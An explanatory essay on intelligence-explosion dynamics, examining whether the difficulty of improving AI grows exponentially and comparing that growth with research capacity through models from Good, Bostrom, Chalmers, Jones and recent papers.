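# How Fast Does Intelligence Get Harder to Improve? Exponential Difficulty and the Intelligence Explosion

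## The claim that intelligence gets harder to improve

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating pace, because each improvement helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known argument for one in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

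The argument doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first. The third might be 10% better than the second, or only 1%, and building it might take a week or a decade. The pace depends on how much work the next gain requires relative to how much the improved machines can do.

In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times more, but "a further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough to match the baby Newton and better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical successor. Science would then develop explosively, meaning far faster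 than any science ever had. On this view, most of the cost comes before human level, and the gains just above it cost little more. Good gave no evidence that the further increase would be small, and guessed 1978 as the date for all this.

Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not. In a footnote, he raised the possibility that a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise, much as a business or a country can be too large. An editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

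The editor's doubt is close to what has become the standard reply to Good, which doesn't assume any upper limit on intelligence. On this view, a machine better than its makers at designing AI can design a better successor, but researchers usually make the easy improvements first. The online essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* says in its subtitle that as AI learns to improve itself, improvements "will become harder to find". Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the question as one of two opposing forces. Increasingly powerful AI systems doing AI research push towards an explosion, and diminishing returns to that research push against it.

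If the feedback loop is stronger than the rising difficulty, progress should keep accelerating once AI does the research, with little time between a system as good as human researchers and one far better. If the loop is weaker, automating research should still speed up progress, but the effect should gradually fade.

"At a rapidly growing rate" can describe the growth of either intelligence or the difficulty of improving it, which is the subject of this section. The philosopher David Thorstad uses a similar phrase for intelligence in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he describes the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of artificial agents will grow "at a rapidly accelerating rate". He rejects this claim, partly because good ideas tend to become harder to find. Rapid growth in difficulty would work against an intelligence explosion.

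### Why expect intelligence to be easy?

DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the online forum LessWrong, argued in a series of posts in 2022 that intelligence gets harder to improve. DragonGod asked why so many people in discussions of AI seem to expect intelligence to be "easy". Intelligence is easy in this sense if, around the human level and just beyond it, investing more computing power, human labour, money or the AI's own thought brings returns that diminish only gently or not at all. DragonGod found this expectation baffling and suspected that returns diminish superlinearly, or faster than in a straight line.

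The difference shows in a chain of AI systems, each of which builds the next. If intelligence is easy to improve, the step from the third system to the fourth might take six months and the step from the seventh to the eighth only one. If it is hard to improve, the earlier step might take one month and the later one six, and the later step might also bring a smaller gain, such as 20 units of intelligence instead of 50. The hard chain still ends in a vastly superhuman system, but it takes a long time to get there.

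DragonGod offered this as a strong intuition, not a proof. DragonGod also asked, fairly, for those who disagree to show a substantial range of intelligence over which the next improvement gets easier as the designer gets smarter. One reader replied that whenever AI had overtaken people on a measurable task, it had passed the human level without slowing down. This is good evidence against a barrier at the human level, but much weaker evidence about whether improvement gets harder, because developers were also increasing their effort. Steady progress with rising effort is what one would expect if each gain took more effort than the last.

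### Kinds of growth

Both sides need a more exact word than "rapidly" to say anything firmer. Absolute growth is the amount a quantity gains in a given time, and percentage growth is that gain relative to the starting amount. In absolute terms, as Thorstad explains, going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same growth as going from 2 to 3. In percentage terms, it is the same as going from 2 to 4, since both are doublings. People usually, but not always, mean percentages when they talk about growth rates, and a quantity's growth can speed up by one measure while it slows down by the other.

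The table gives a small example of each of the five kinds of growth that matter here. The steps in the first four rows are equally long.

| Kind of growth | Example | Percentage growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 100, 50, 33, 25 |
| Polynomial | 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 | 300, 125, 78, 56 |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| Super-exponential | 100, 110, 132, 172, 240 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
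| Singular | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 at years 0, 2, 3, 3½, 3¾ | 100 every time, but each step takes half as long as the one before |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of time, here the square, so the amount added at each step rises while the percentage growth rate falls. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, so the amount added rises while the percentage rate stays constant. Whether exponential growth counts as "accelerating" therefore depends on which measure the speaker means.

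People often use "exponential" to mean very fast, but exponential growth can be slow. A post from Princeton CITP, a centre for information technology policy, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Growth is exponential in both cases, but the second would matter much more.

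Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, describes a fast takeoff in which capabilities might double every month, then every week, then every day, instead of every year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of AI systems that improve AI, gives the series in the table, in which a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would double within the tenth month alone, but it would still be finite on every date.

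Singular growth reaches infinity at a finite date in the mathematical model. The example in the table is a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, as retold in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In it, AI systems do all the research that makes computers faster, and they run on those same computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Two years plus one plus a half plus a quarter, continued forever, adds up to four years, and by then the model has gone through infinitely many doublings.

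The model works only because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. The reply to Good is that this assumption is false. The chip industry's record is evidence against it, since, according to the paper, keeping up the historical pace of improvement has taken more and more labour.

Hyperbolic growth is the most common kind of singular growth in this literature. In Thorstad's account of a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but people who use such models think the curve could fit well over a long stretch of progress before it stops fitting. Sometimes it stops fitting early, as Thorstad illustrates with world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 paper fitted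 a hyperbola to the trend and found that population would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

A single equation covers most of these cases. Let the speed at which a quantity x grows depend on a power of its own size:

dx/dt = k·xᵖ

Here k is a positive constant and p sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. When p is 0, growth is linear. When p is ½, x grows as the square of time. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is above 1, even 1.01, it is singular. No value of p gives growth that is super-exponential but still finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that a common way of modelling AI progress therefore conflates two very different kinds of explosion. Replacing the power of x with x·log x gives the missing case. The percentage growth rate is then proportional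 to log x, which keeps rising, but too slowly for x to reach infinity by any particular date.

All of these words also apply to difficulty, except that intelligence grows over time, while difficulty grows with the level of intelligence already reached. If successive units of intelligence take 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 years of one researcher's work, difficulty is exponential, however quickly a larger team could complete them.

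### Logarithmic scales

A logarithmic scale rises by one unit each time a quantity is multiplied by a fixed factor, rather than each time a fixed amount is added, as on an ordinary scale. If the factor is ten, the values 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 become 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the factor is two, the exponential series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 becomes the linear series 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, although the underlying progress is the same.

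One of DragonGod's own arguments uses such a scale. It measures predictive accuracy by how far the error rate has fallen, so going from 90% to 99% correct is the same size of step as going from 99% to 99.9%, because each cuts errors to a tenth. If an insurer is 90% sure that a customer will never claim on a policy that pays out $1,000,000, the expected payout is $100,000. At 99% it is $10,000, and at 99.9% it is $1,000. The first step in accuracy is worth $90,000 to the insurer, the second $9,000 and the third $900, so equal steps bring sharply shrinking rewards.

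Another forum member replied with a counterexample: a plan with many consecutive steps, where one mistake ruins the whole plan. A planner who gets each step right 99% of the time can plan about ten steps before the risk of failure reaches 10%. At 99.9%, the planner can plan about a hundred. The improvement that was worth a tenth as much to the insurer as the previous one lets the planner make plans ten times as long. Both calculations are correct, so the insurance example cannot support a general claim about diminishing returns. The example is also about how useful intelligence is, and more intelligence could be very useful to a system but still very hard to get.

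How quickly intelligence gets harder to improve also depends on the scale used to measure it. Another LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, equates intelligence with the logarithm of effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. If the logarithm is base ten, each further unit of intelligence takes ten times as much effective compute as the one before. This exponential increase follows from the definition of the scale and doesn't depend on any measurement of how hard AI research is.

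## Defining the difficulty of the next gain

The difficulty of improving intelligence, D(I), is the research effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence, starting from level I. A natural unit of effort is the researcher-year, which is a year's work by one researcher of a fixed standard. If D(100) is 50 researcher-years, one researcher needs 50 years to go from 100 units to 101, and 50 researchers need one year, as long as they don't duplicate each other's work.

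The return to research is the reciprocal of difficulty, 1/D(I). If the next unit of intelligence takes 50 researcher-years, one researcher-year brings a fiftieth of a unit. Diminishing returns therefore mean the same thing as rising difficulty.

The total cost of getting from one level to another is the sum of the difficulties along the way. If four successive units take 1, 3, 9 and 27 researcher-years, the total is 40. When intelligence rises smoothly instead of in whole steps, the sum becomes an integral:

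total cost = ∫ D(I) dI, from the starting level to the final level

The definition must hold the researcher's ability fixed because better AI systems do the same work faster. Suppose a new system does research twice as fast as its predecessor, and the next unit takes 50% more work than the last. The new system gains that unit in three quarters of the time the last one took, even though it is harder to gain. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which discusses AI systems that help build their successors, also says that improvements can take more and more work while progress speeds up in calendar time. It gives writing, printing and digital networks as examples of what can offset the extra work. They preserve and spread knowledge, so more people can work in parallel and fewer have to repeat old work.

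In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) applied this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers produce the doublings, so Yudkowsky argued that there must be an underlying difficulty curve, and that faster engineers would move along it faster. The curve is hard to observe directly because charts of progress over time, including charts of AI test scores, show only how quickly the engineers of the day advanced.

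### Recalcitrance

Research capacity, P(I), is the research effort that AI systems at level I supply per unit of time. If these systems do all the research, intelligence rises at the speed

dI/dt = P(I)/D(I)

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a version of this equation in which the speed of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, describes optimisation power as the effort that goes into making a system smarter and recalcitrance as the difficulty of doing so. Recalcitrance is therefore D(I), and optimisation power is P(I) plus whatever people contribute. The guide calls the equation true by definition, so it yields no predictions until someone specifies how effort and recalcitrance change.

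Bostrom judged recalcitrance separately for each way of raising intelligence. Better diet and public health bring steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement should get easier as methods improve, and then harder. He expected the recalcitrance of whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) to fall after the first human-level emulation and eventually rise again. It would fall because engineers could then edit software instead of scanning tissue. He found AI algorithms hard to judge, but thought their recalcitrance could be very low if everything else was ready and only one key insight was missing. D(I) can therefore fall for a while, or drop suddenly when someone finds a better method.

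Bostrom thought recalcitrance was likely to decline around human level, which is partly why he thought a transition to superintelligence was more likely to take minutes to years than decades. The easy gains he had in mind included buying more hardware and letting the AI read the whole internet. One member of the reading group replied that developers would probably have used up such gains on the way to human level. The reply has proved right about reading, since developers now train language models on a large part of the internet from the start.

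Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, pointed out that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimisation power or recalcitrance, and worked through two cases in which optimisation power rises linearly with intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a constant amount per year. For instance, if a system at level I supplies 2I units of effort a year and the next unit of intelligence takes I units of effort, intelligence rises by two units every year.

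Benthall also wrote that Bostrom doesn't mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing with intelligence. This is too strong, since Bostrom often expected diminishing returns, but his conclusion does depend on them arriving late. In Benthall's second case, difficulty rises gently, yet this is enough to prevent an explosion because research capacity rises gently too.

### Exponential, slower and faster

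The kinds of difficulty differ in their percentage growth. Let h(I) be the proportional growth of difficulty at level I:

h(I) = d ln D/dI = (1/D) · dD/dI

If h is 0.05, difficulty rises by about 5% with the next unit of intelligence. For larger values, the percentage increase is noticeably greater than 100 times h because difficulty compounds within the unit. If h is constant, each unit multiplies difficulty by eʰ, so difficulty doubles with every unit when h is 0.69 and triples when h is 1.10.

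Difficulty grows exponentially when h is constant and above zero. It grows faster than exponentially when h keeps rising, and more slowly when h falls towards zero. The table gives an example of each, starting from a difficulty of 1.

| Difficulty | Formula for D(I) | D at levels 1 to 6 | Each as a multiple of the last | h(I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential | I³ | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, 216 | 8, 3.4, 2.4, 2.0, 1.7 | 3/I, falling |
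| Exponential | 3^(I−1) | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1.10, constant |
| Faster than exponential | 2^(I(I−1)/2) | 1, 2, 8, 64, 1,024, 32,768 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 0.69(I − ½), rising |

If difficulty is a power of intelligence, D = Iᵏ, its proportional growth is h = k/I. A larger k raises h at every level, but h still falls towards zero as I grows. For the cubes in the table (k = 3), the step at level 101 is only 3% harder than the step at level 100.

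The exponential row rises more slowly than the cube at first. At level 5 it is 81 and the cube is 125, but it overtakes the cube at level 6, and by level 10 it is 19,683 against the cube's 1,000. An exponential that rises by 1% per unit would also eventually overtake the cube, but it would take much longer.

When difficulty grows exponentially, so does total effort. In the table's example, the first four units take 40 researcher-years together and the fifth takes 81, slightly more than twice as much. Each further unit therefore roughly triples the total effort. This means intelligence grows as the logarithm of total effort, which is why some writers say "logarithmic returns" when they mean exponential difficulty.

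Burtsev (2026) uses the same measure in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* and calls it "frontier hardness". It is the rate at which research productivity falls as capability rises, leaving aside any help from better AI. Since productivity is 1/D, frontier hardness is h. Burtsev measures capability by the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard, on a logarithmic scale, so capability rises by 0.69 each time that cost halves.

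In his main example, difficulty grows faster than exponentially. Capability x starts at 0 and has an effective limit of 1, and h equals 2/(1 − x), so h rises from 2 at the start to 4 at the halfway point and 10 at 0.8. Difficulty is 4 times its starting value at the halfway point and 25 times at 0.8. If getting halfway takes one unit of total effort, reaching 0.8 takes four, reaching 0.99 takes 99, and no finite amount of effort reaches the limit.

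Burtsev chose these numbers for illustration. The limit also applies to one research paradigm, and a new architecture or scientific advance could move it. Difficulty could therefore rise faster than exponentially within each approach to AI but more slowly across the whole field if researchers kept finding new approaches.

### What "grows rapidly" can mean

Someone who says that the difficulty of improving intelligence grows rapidly might mean any of these:

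- D rises: 100, 101, 102, 103.
- D rises by growing amounts: 1, 8, 27, 64.
- D rises by a constant percentage: 1, 3, 9, 27.
- D rises by a growing percentage: 1, 2, 8, 64.

"Exponential or faster" means that difficulty grows by a constant or growing percentage with each unit of intelligence. This is a stronger claim than saying that difficulty rises, or that it rises by growing amounts, because those are also true of curves whose percentage growth fades away. Suppose difficulty grows as the cube of intelligence and research capacity grows by just 1% per unit. Difficulty grows faster at first, but once intelligence passes 300 units, it grows by less than 1% per unit and capacity starts to catch up. If difficulty grew by 2% per unit forever, capacity would never catch up. Whether rising difficulty can prevent an explosion therefore depends on how its percentage growth compares with that of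 research capacity.

DragonGod's "hard intelligence hypothesis" is formally a weak version of the claim that intelligence gets harder to improve. It holds that returns scale sublinearly with the resources spent on raising intelligence, so doubling the resources less than doubles the gain. If intelligence grew as the square root of total effort, for example, successive units of intelligence would take 1, 3, 5 and 7 units of effort. The hypothesis would be true, even though difficulty would rise only linearly. DragonGod recognized that the definition left the strength of the effect open, and suggested classifying "hardness" by how sublinear the returns are.

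DragonGod also pictured the hypothesis as a graph of the gain in intelligence from each AI system to its successor, plotted against the builder's intelligence, with effort held constant. The curve would be very sublinear. DragonGod expected the gains to shrink, which requires a curve that goes down, but a sublinear curve can still go up. For example, if the gain were the square root of the builder's intelligence, a system at 100 units would build a successor 10 units smarter than itself, and a system at 400 would build one 20 units smarter.

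### Measures of the whole feedback loop

Several well-known formulations measure the result of using improved AI for AI research, which depends on both P and D. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) identified a "proportionality thesis" as the crucial assumption in Good's argument: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

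In his formal version, G is a system's intelligence and G′ is the intelligence of the best system it can create. If one system's G is 10% higher than another's, its G′ must be at least 10% higher too. So if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and 25 such steps increase intelligence more than tenfold.

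The thesis can fail if a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still expected a 10% gain to lead to a larger one, because small differences in ability among people seem to lead to large differences in what they design. He compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who designed nothing important. This is decent evidence that research capacity rises steeply with intelligence, but it isn't evidence about whether the next design is harder than the last.

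In a later wording, which Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers's thesis is that increasing intelligence by δ increases the intelligence of the systems one can design by δ. If δ is a percentage, a chain that starts 100, 110 continues with 121 and 133. If δ is a fixed amount, the chain continues with 120 and 130, and growth is only linear. In the earlier paper, Chalmers allowed δ to be a ratio, which gives the stronger version.

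If every generation takes the same time, the gain per generation is roughly proportional to P(I)/D(I), and the thesis requires this ratio to rise at least as fast as intelligence. D(I) can rise exponentially without refuting the thesis, provided P(I) rises even faster.

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An investment of computing power, faster computers or better algorithms yields cognitive labour, and the return is how much that labour adds to the size, speed or design of the minds that do it. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of neutrons each neutron produces. When k is above 1, the reaction grows. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. *Why AI may not foom* (2012), a post on LessWrong, objects that the comparison gives little idea of how long a round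 of AI improvement would take. This is a fair objection about timing, but k still describes the threshold clearly.

Yudkowsky's scenario with k below 1, the "intelligence fizzle", is based on exponential difficulty. He described, without endorsing it, the argument that most interesting computing tasks need exponentially more computing power for each linear gain in performance, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of log(w). If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log(w)), and the returns quickly stop growing. With a million units of work and base-10 logarithms, the first return is 6 and the second is about 6.000003.

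The calculation also assumes that 6 units of intelligence can do only 6 more units of research work. If they could do another million, the second return would be 6.3. Reinvestment would then add about 100,000 times as much, with no change in difficulty.

DragonGod tried to formalise returns on cognitive reinvestment with a family tree of AI systems. Each system has a fixed time to build a successor, the most capable system it can create with all its resources. A system that fails to build anything better counts as its own successor and can try again in the next generation, so no generation is less intelligent than the last. DragonGod also assumed that every successor shares its parent's values and interests, because the aim was to find an upper limit on how fast AI could improve.

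One reader objected that the post was all definitions, with no results to argue about. DragonGod later disowned it, calling it a "terrible framework" and saying that the family tree was the wrong approach and the rigour premature. Like the other measures of the loop, the family tree on its own also can't show whether gains shrink from one generation to the next because the problems got harder or because the successors' extra intelligence was of little use in research.

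### Jones's growth equation

Economists faced a similar problem with technology in general. In many early models of growth through research, more research effort meant permanently faster growth. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradicted this, and proposed a modified model. Its central equation, as given in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is

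dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the technology level, L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. In applications to AI, A usually measures software, scaled so that doubling A doubles the research labour a fixed stock of computers supplies.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes". When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ is ½, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as many researchers, because some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

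The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly researchers use up the easier ideas, a process called "fishing out". When β is 0, a researcher achieves the same percentage improvement per year at any technology level. When β is 1, each doubling of the technology level halves that percentage.

Jones's equation translates into difficulty in a few steps. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If intelligence is I = ln A, this growth rate is dI/dt, and A^(−β) is e^(−βI). With λ set to 1,

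dI/dt = δ · L · e^(−βI)

The researchers supply L units of effort a year, so the effort per unit of intelligence is L divided by dI/dt:

D(I) = e^(βI)/δ

The proportional growth of difficulty, h, is therefore β. Economists who say that "ideas get harder to find" and give a positive value for β are describing exponential difficulty, with technology measured on a logarithmic scale.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) carries out the corresponding integral for AI research. With λ = 1, the total effort needed to raise technology from A₀ to A is

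(A^β − A₀^β)/(βδ)

If β is 1, doubling technology from 1 to 2 takes 1/δ units of effort, doubling it from 2 to 4 takes 2/δ, and doubling it from 4 to 8 takes 4/δ.

*Why AI may not foom* describes much the same picture without the equation. It assumes that an AI first makes the improvements that yield the most gain per unit of labour, and it groups these into "tiers" that each double the quality of the AI's software. If each tier takes twice as much labour as the one before, difficulty is exponential, with β = 1, and in the post's model software quality grows exponentially. Growth is slower than exponential if the labour more than doubles from one tier to the next, and faster if it less than doubles.

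Economists call the general version a quality ladder. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) describes a ladder on which each rung raises productivity by a fixed percentage and is harder to climb than the last.

Jones puts β at roughly 3 for the US economy, assuming λ = 1, and at roughly 0.2 for Moore's law. Doubling technology therefore multiplies difficulty by 8 for the economy but by only 1.15 for Moore's law. Difficulty is called exponential in both cases, so the label doesn't specify how fast it rises.

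Duplicated effort complicates the definition of D(I) because it makes the effort per unit of intelligence depend on how many people work at once. With λ at ½, a team of 100 researchers advances ten times as fast as one researcher, so it uses ten times as many researcher-years for the same gain. If the team stays the same size, duplication raises difficulty by the same factor at every level, and h still equals β. If the team grows as technology improves, the effort needed for each gain rises faster than β alone implies. Someone who ignored duplication would then mistake some of the extra effort caused by the larger team for ideas getting harder to find.

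Jones's equation also treats β as constant, so it can't represent difficulty that grows faster than exponentially on this scale. A positive estimate of β is evidence that percentage improvements get harder, but testing whether difficulty grows exponentially would require estimating β separately at low and high levels of technology and checking whether it stays the same.

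## When exponential difficulty prevents an explosion

If AI systems do all the research, intelligence rises at a rate equal to research capacity divided by difficulty, dI/dt = P(I)/D(I), so the next unit of intelligence takes roughly D(I)/P(I) years. If capacity and difficulty both double from one unit to the next, each unit takes as long as the last. Exponential difficulty can therefore prevent an explosion only if capacity doesn't grow faster than difficulty.

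The simplest assumption is that research capacity is proportional to intelligence, or P = I. In Benthall's two cases, constant difficulty then gives exponential growth, and difficulty proportional to intelligence gives linear growth. Exponential difficulty slows progress far more. Suppose difficulty doubles with each unit of intelligence, and the step from level 10 to level 11 takes a year. At level 20, difficulty is 1,024 times as high but capacity is only twice as high, so the next unit takes 512 years. At level 30, the next unit takes about 350,000 years. Intelligence keeps rising, but only roughly as the logarithm of time.

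Making capacity a higher power of intelligence only postpones the slowdown. If P = I¹⁰, going from level 10 to level 11 multiplies capacity by 2.6, so progress speeds up at first even though difficulty doubles. From level 14 on, each additional level less than doubles capacity, and at level 100 it adds only about 10%. Capacity has to grow exponentially with intelligence to keep up with exponential difficulty indefinitely.

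### Why research capacity may grow exponentially

If a data centre can run 1,000 AI researchers, software that halves the computation each one needs lets the same chips run 2,000, and a second such improvement lets them run 4,000. Research capacity is then proportional to the technology level, A. On the logarithmic scale I = ln A, A is eᴵ, so capacity is exponential in I. This follows from counting each doubling of efficiency as an equal step, and doesn't require a slightly smarter system to be vastly better at research. The same choice of scale is why Jones's "ideas get harder to find" became exponential difficulty.

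In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption when they set research labour proportional to A. This is easy to justify if A measures how efficiently AI systems run, but harder if it measures how efficiently developers can train a system of a given ability, because better training produces smarter researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that smarter systems add to the effective number of researchers in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. The true effect could also be more than proportional, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

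The first fully automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, per day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though their range is 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's.

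A bigger workforce makes every step faster, but it doesn't determine whether each step is shorter or longer than the last. If ten times as many researchers made progress ten times as fast, steps of 10, 15 and 22.5 months would become steps of 1, 1.5 and 2.25 months, and each would still take 50% longer than the one before.

Capacity may also grow more slowly than the number of AI researchers, because research needs experiments and experiments need chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the outcome depends heavily on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. If researchers are a poor substitute for chips, a fixed stock of chips limits effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Any exponential difficulty, even 1% per unit, would then prevent an explosion. The paper finds that an explosion would still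 be possible if past progress made further progress easier, but then a fixed team of human researchers could produce one too.

The paper also covers an intermediate case, in which capacity keeps growing but more slowly than the number of researchers. If researchers and chips contribute equally, doubling the number of researchers raises capacity by only about 41% (a factor of √2). Difficulty would then outgrow capacity if it rose by more than 41% with each doubling of efficiency.

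### An example in steps

In Forethought's toy model of rising difficulty and growing research capacity, AI systems write research papers. Once they have written enough, their software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many systems. The next doubling in efficiency takes more papers, but there are also more systems to write them.

The table shows five doublings under three assumptions about how fast the required effort rises. The first doubling takes one unit of effort and one unit of time. The time for each later doubling is the effort it requires divided by research capacity.

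| Doubling | Research capacity | Time if cost rises 1.5-fold | Time if cost rises 2-fold | Time if cost rises 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.56 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.42 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.32 | 1 | 5.06 |

Difficulty is exponential in each of these cases, meaning that every doubling of capacity takes a fixed multiple of the effort the last one took. The first doubling starts with one unit of capacity and takes one unit of effort and one unit of time. If the effort rises 1.5-fold with each doubling, the second takes 1.5 units of effort, which two units of capacity complete in 0.75 units of time. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, so even an endless series of them would finish within 4 units of time (1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + … = 4). If the effort doubles each time, every doubling takes the same time. If it triples,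 each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

In Forethought's version, the first doubling of software efficiency takes two months. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient, take about seven and a half months. If each requires twice as much work, they take 20 months, and if each requires three times as much, they take almost 19 years.

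Progress can be fast for a while even when difficulty rises too steeply for an explosion. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month and each one after that takes 35% longer. The first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes roughly 30 times as efficient in less than a year. Yet each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work as the last, well above the threshold of 2 beyond which exponential difficulty prevents an explosion.

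### The general solution

The same contest can be written as an equation. Let research capacity be P = e^(bI) and difficulty be D = e^(aI), where a and b are positive constants. The constant a is the proportional growth of difficulty, h, and b is the corresponding rate for capacity. Then

dI/dt = e^((b−a)I)

Time is in units that make I rise at a speed of 1 at the start, when I = 0 and A = 1. If capacity grows faster than difficulty, a is less than b, and collecting the terms in I on one side gives

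e^(−(b−a)I) dI = dt

Integrating both sides from the start gives

1 − e^(−(b−a)I) = (b − a)t

The left-hand side approaches 1 as intelligence rises, but reaches 1 only when I is infinite. The right-hand side reaches 1 at t = 1/(b − a), so intelligence becomes infinite at that time. The table gives the solutions for all three cases.

| Growth rates | Intelligence, I | Technology level, A | Kind of growth in A |
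|---|---|---|---|
| a < b | −ln(1 − (b−a)t)/(b−a) | (1 − (b−a)t)^(−1/(b−a)) | Singular |
| a = b | t | eᵗ | Exponential |
| a > b | ln(1 + (a−b)t)/(a−b) | (1 + (a−b)t)^(1/(a−b)) | Polynomial |

If difficulty grows faster than capacity (a > b), intelligence grows as the logarithm of time and technology as a power of time. Technology grows linearly when a exceeds b by 1, and roughly as the square of time when a exceeds b by ½. Its percentage growth rate keeps falling but never reaches zero.

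If the two rates are equal, intelligence grows linearly and technology exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* would not count this as an explosion, because its definition requires AI progress to keep raising the growth rate of technology. Technology could still improve quickly, since software that doubled in efficiency every two months would be 64 times as efficient after a year. The two rates are very unlikely to be exactly equal by chance, but Forethought suggests that people might keep progress close to this path by adding barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow.

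*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses b − a = 0.39, a value from Chan and colleagues, to calculate the date of the singularity, when software becomes infinitely efficient. If software starts out improving at a rate that, held constant, would double its efficiency in 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 16.65 months. The first doubling then takes only 3.94 months, because growth speeds up. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, the singularity comes after 19 months. The paper offers these dates as illustrations, not forecasts.

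Real research advances less smoothly than these equations imply. In Li and colleagues' own model, improvements arrive at random, and each one multiplies the technology level by some factor. If every idea improves software by 10% and b − a is 0.39, the average wait for the next idea gets about 4% shorter each time. In the model, randomness affects when an explosion happens, but an explosion is still certain if a is less than b and impossible otherwise.

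### The returns ratio

The returns ratio, r, is the number of times software efficiency, A, doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. When difficulty grows exponentially with intelligence, I, the total effort needed to reach a high level of intelligence is roughly proportional to e^(aI), which equals Aᵃ. Doubling total effort therefore doubles Aᵃ, which means that A doubles 1/a times and r is 1/a. If a is ½, for example, A doubles twice and r is 2.

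When capacity is proportional to A, b is 1, so 1/a equals b/a. In the step example, r is 1.71 if each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the one before, 1 if it takes twice as much, and 0.63 if it takes three times as much. Forethought counts an improvement in AI capabilities as one doubling of software if it raises the systems' cognitive output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This makes b equal to 1 by definition, apart from duplicated work. Real software progress is difficult to measure on this scale.

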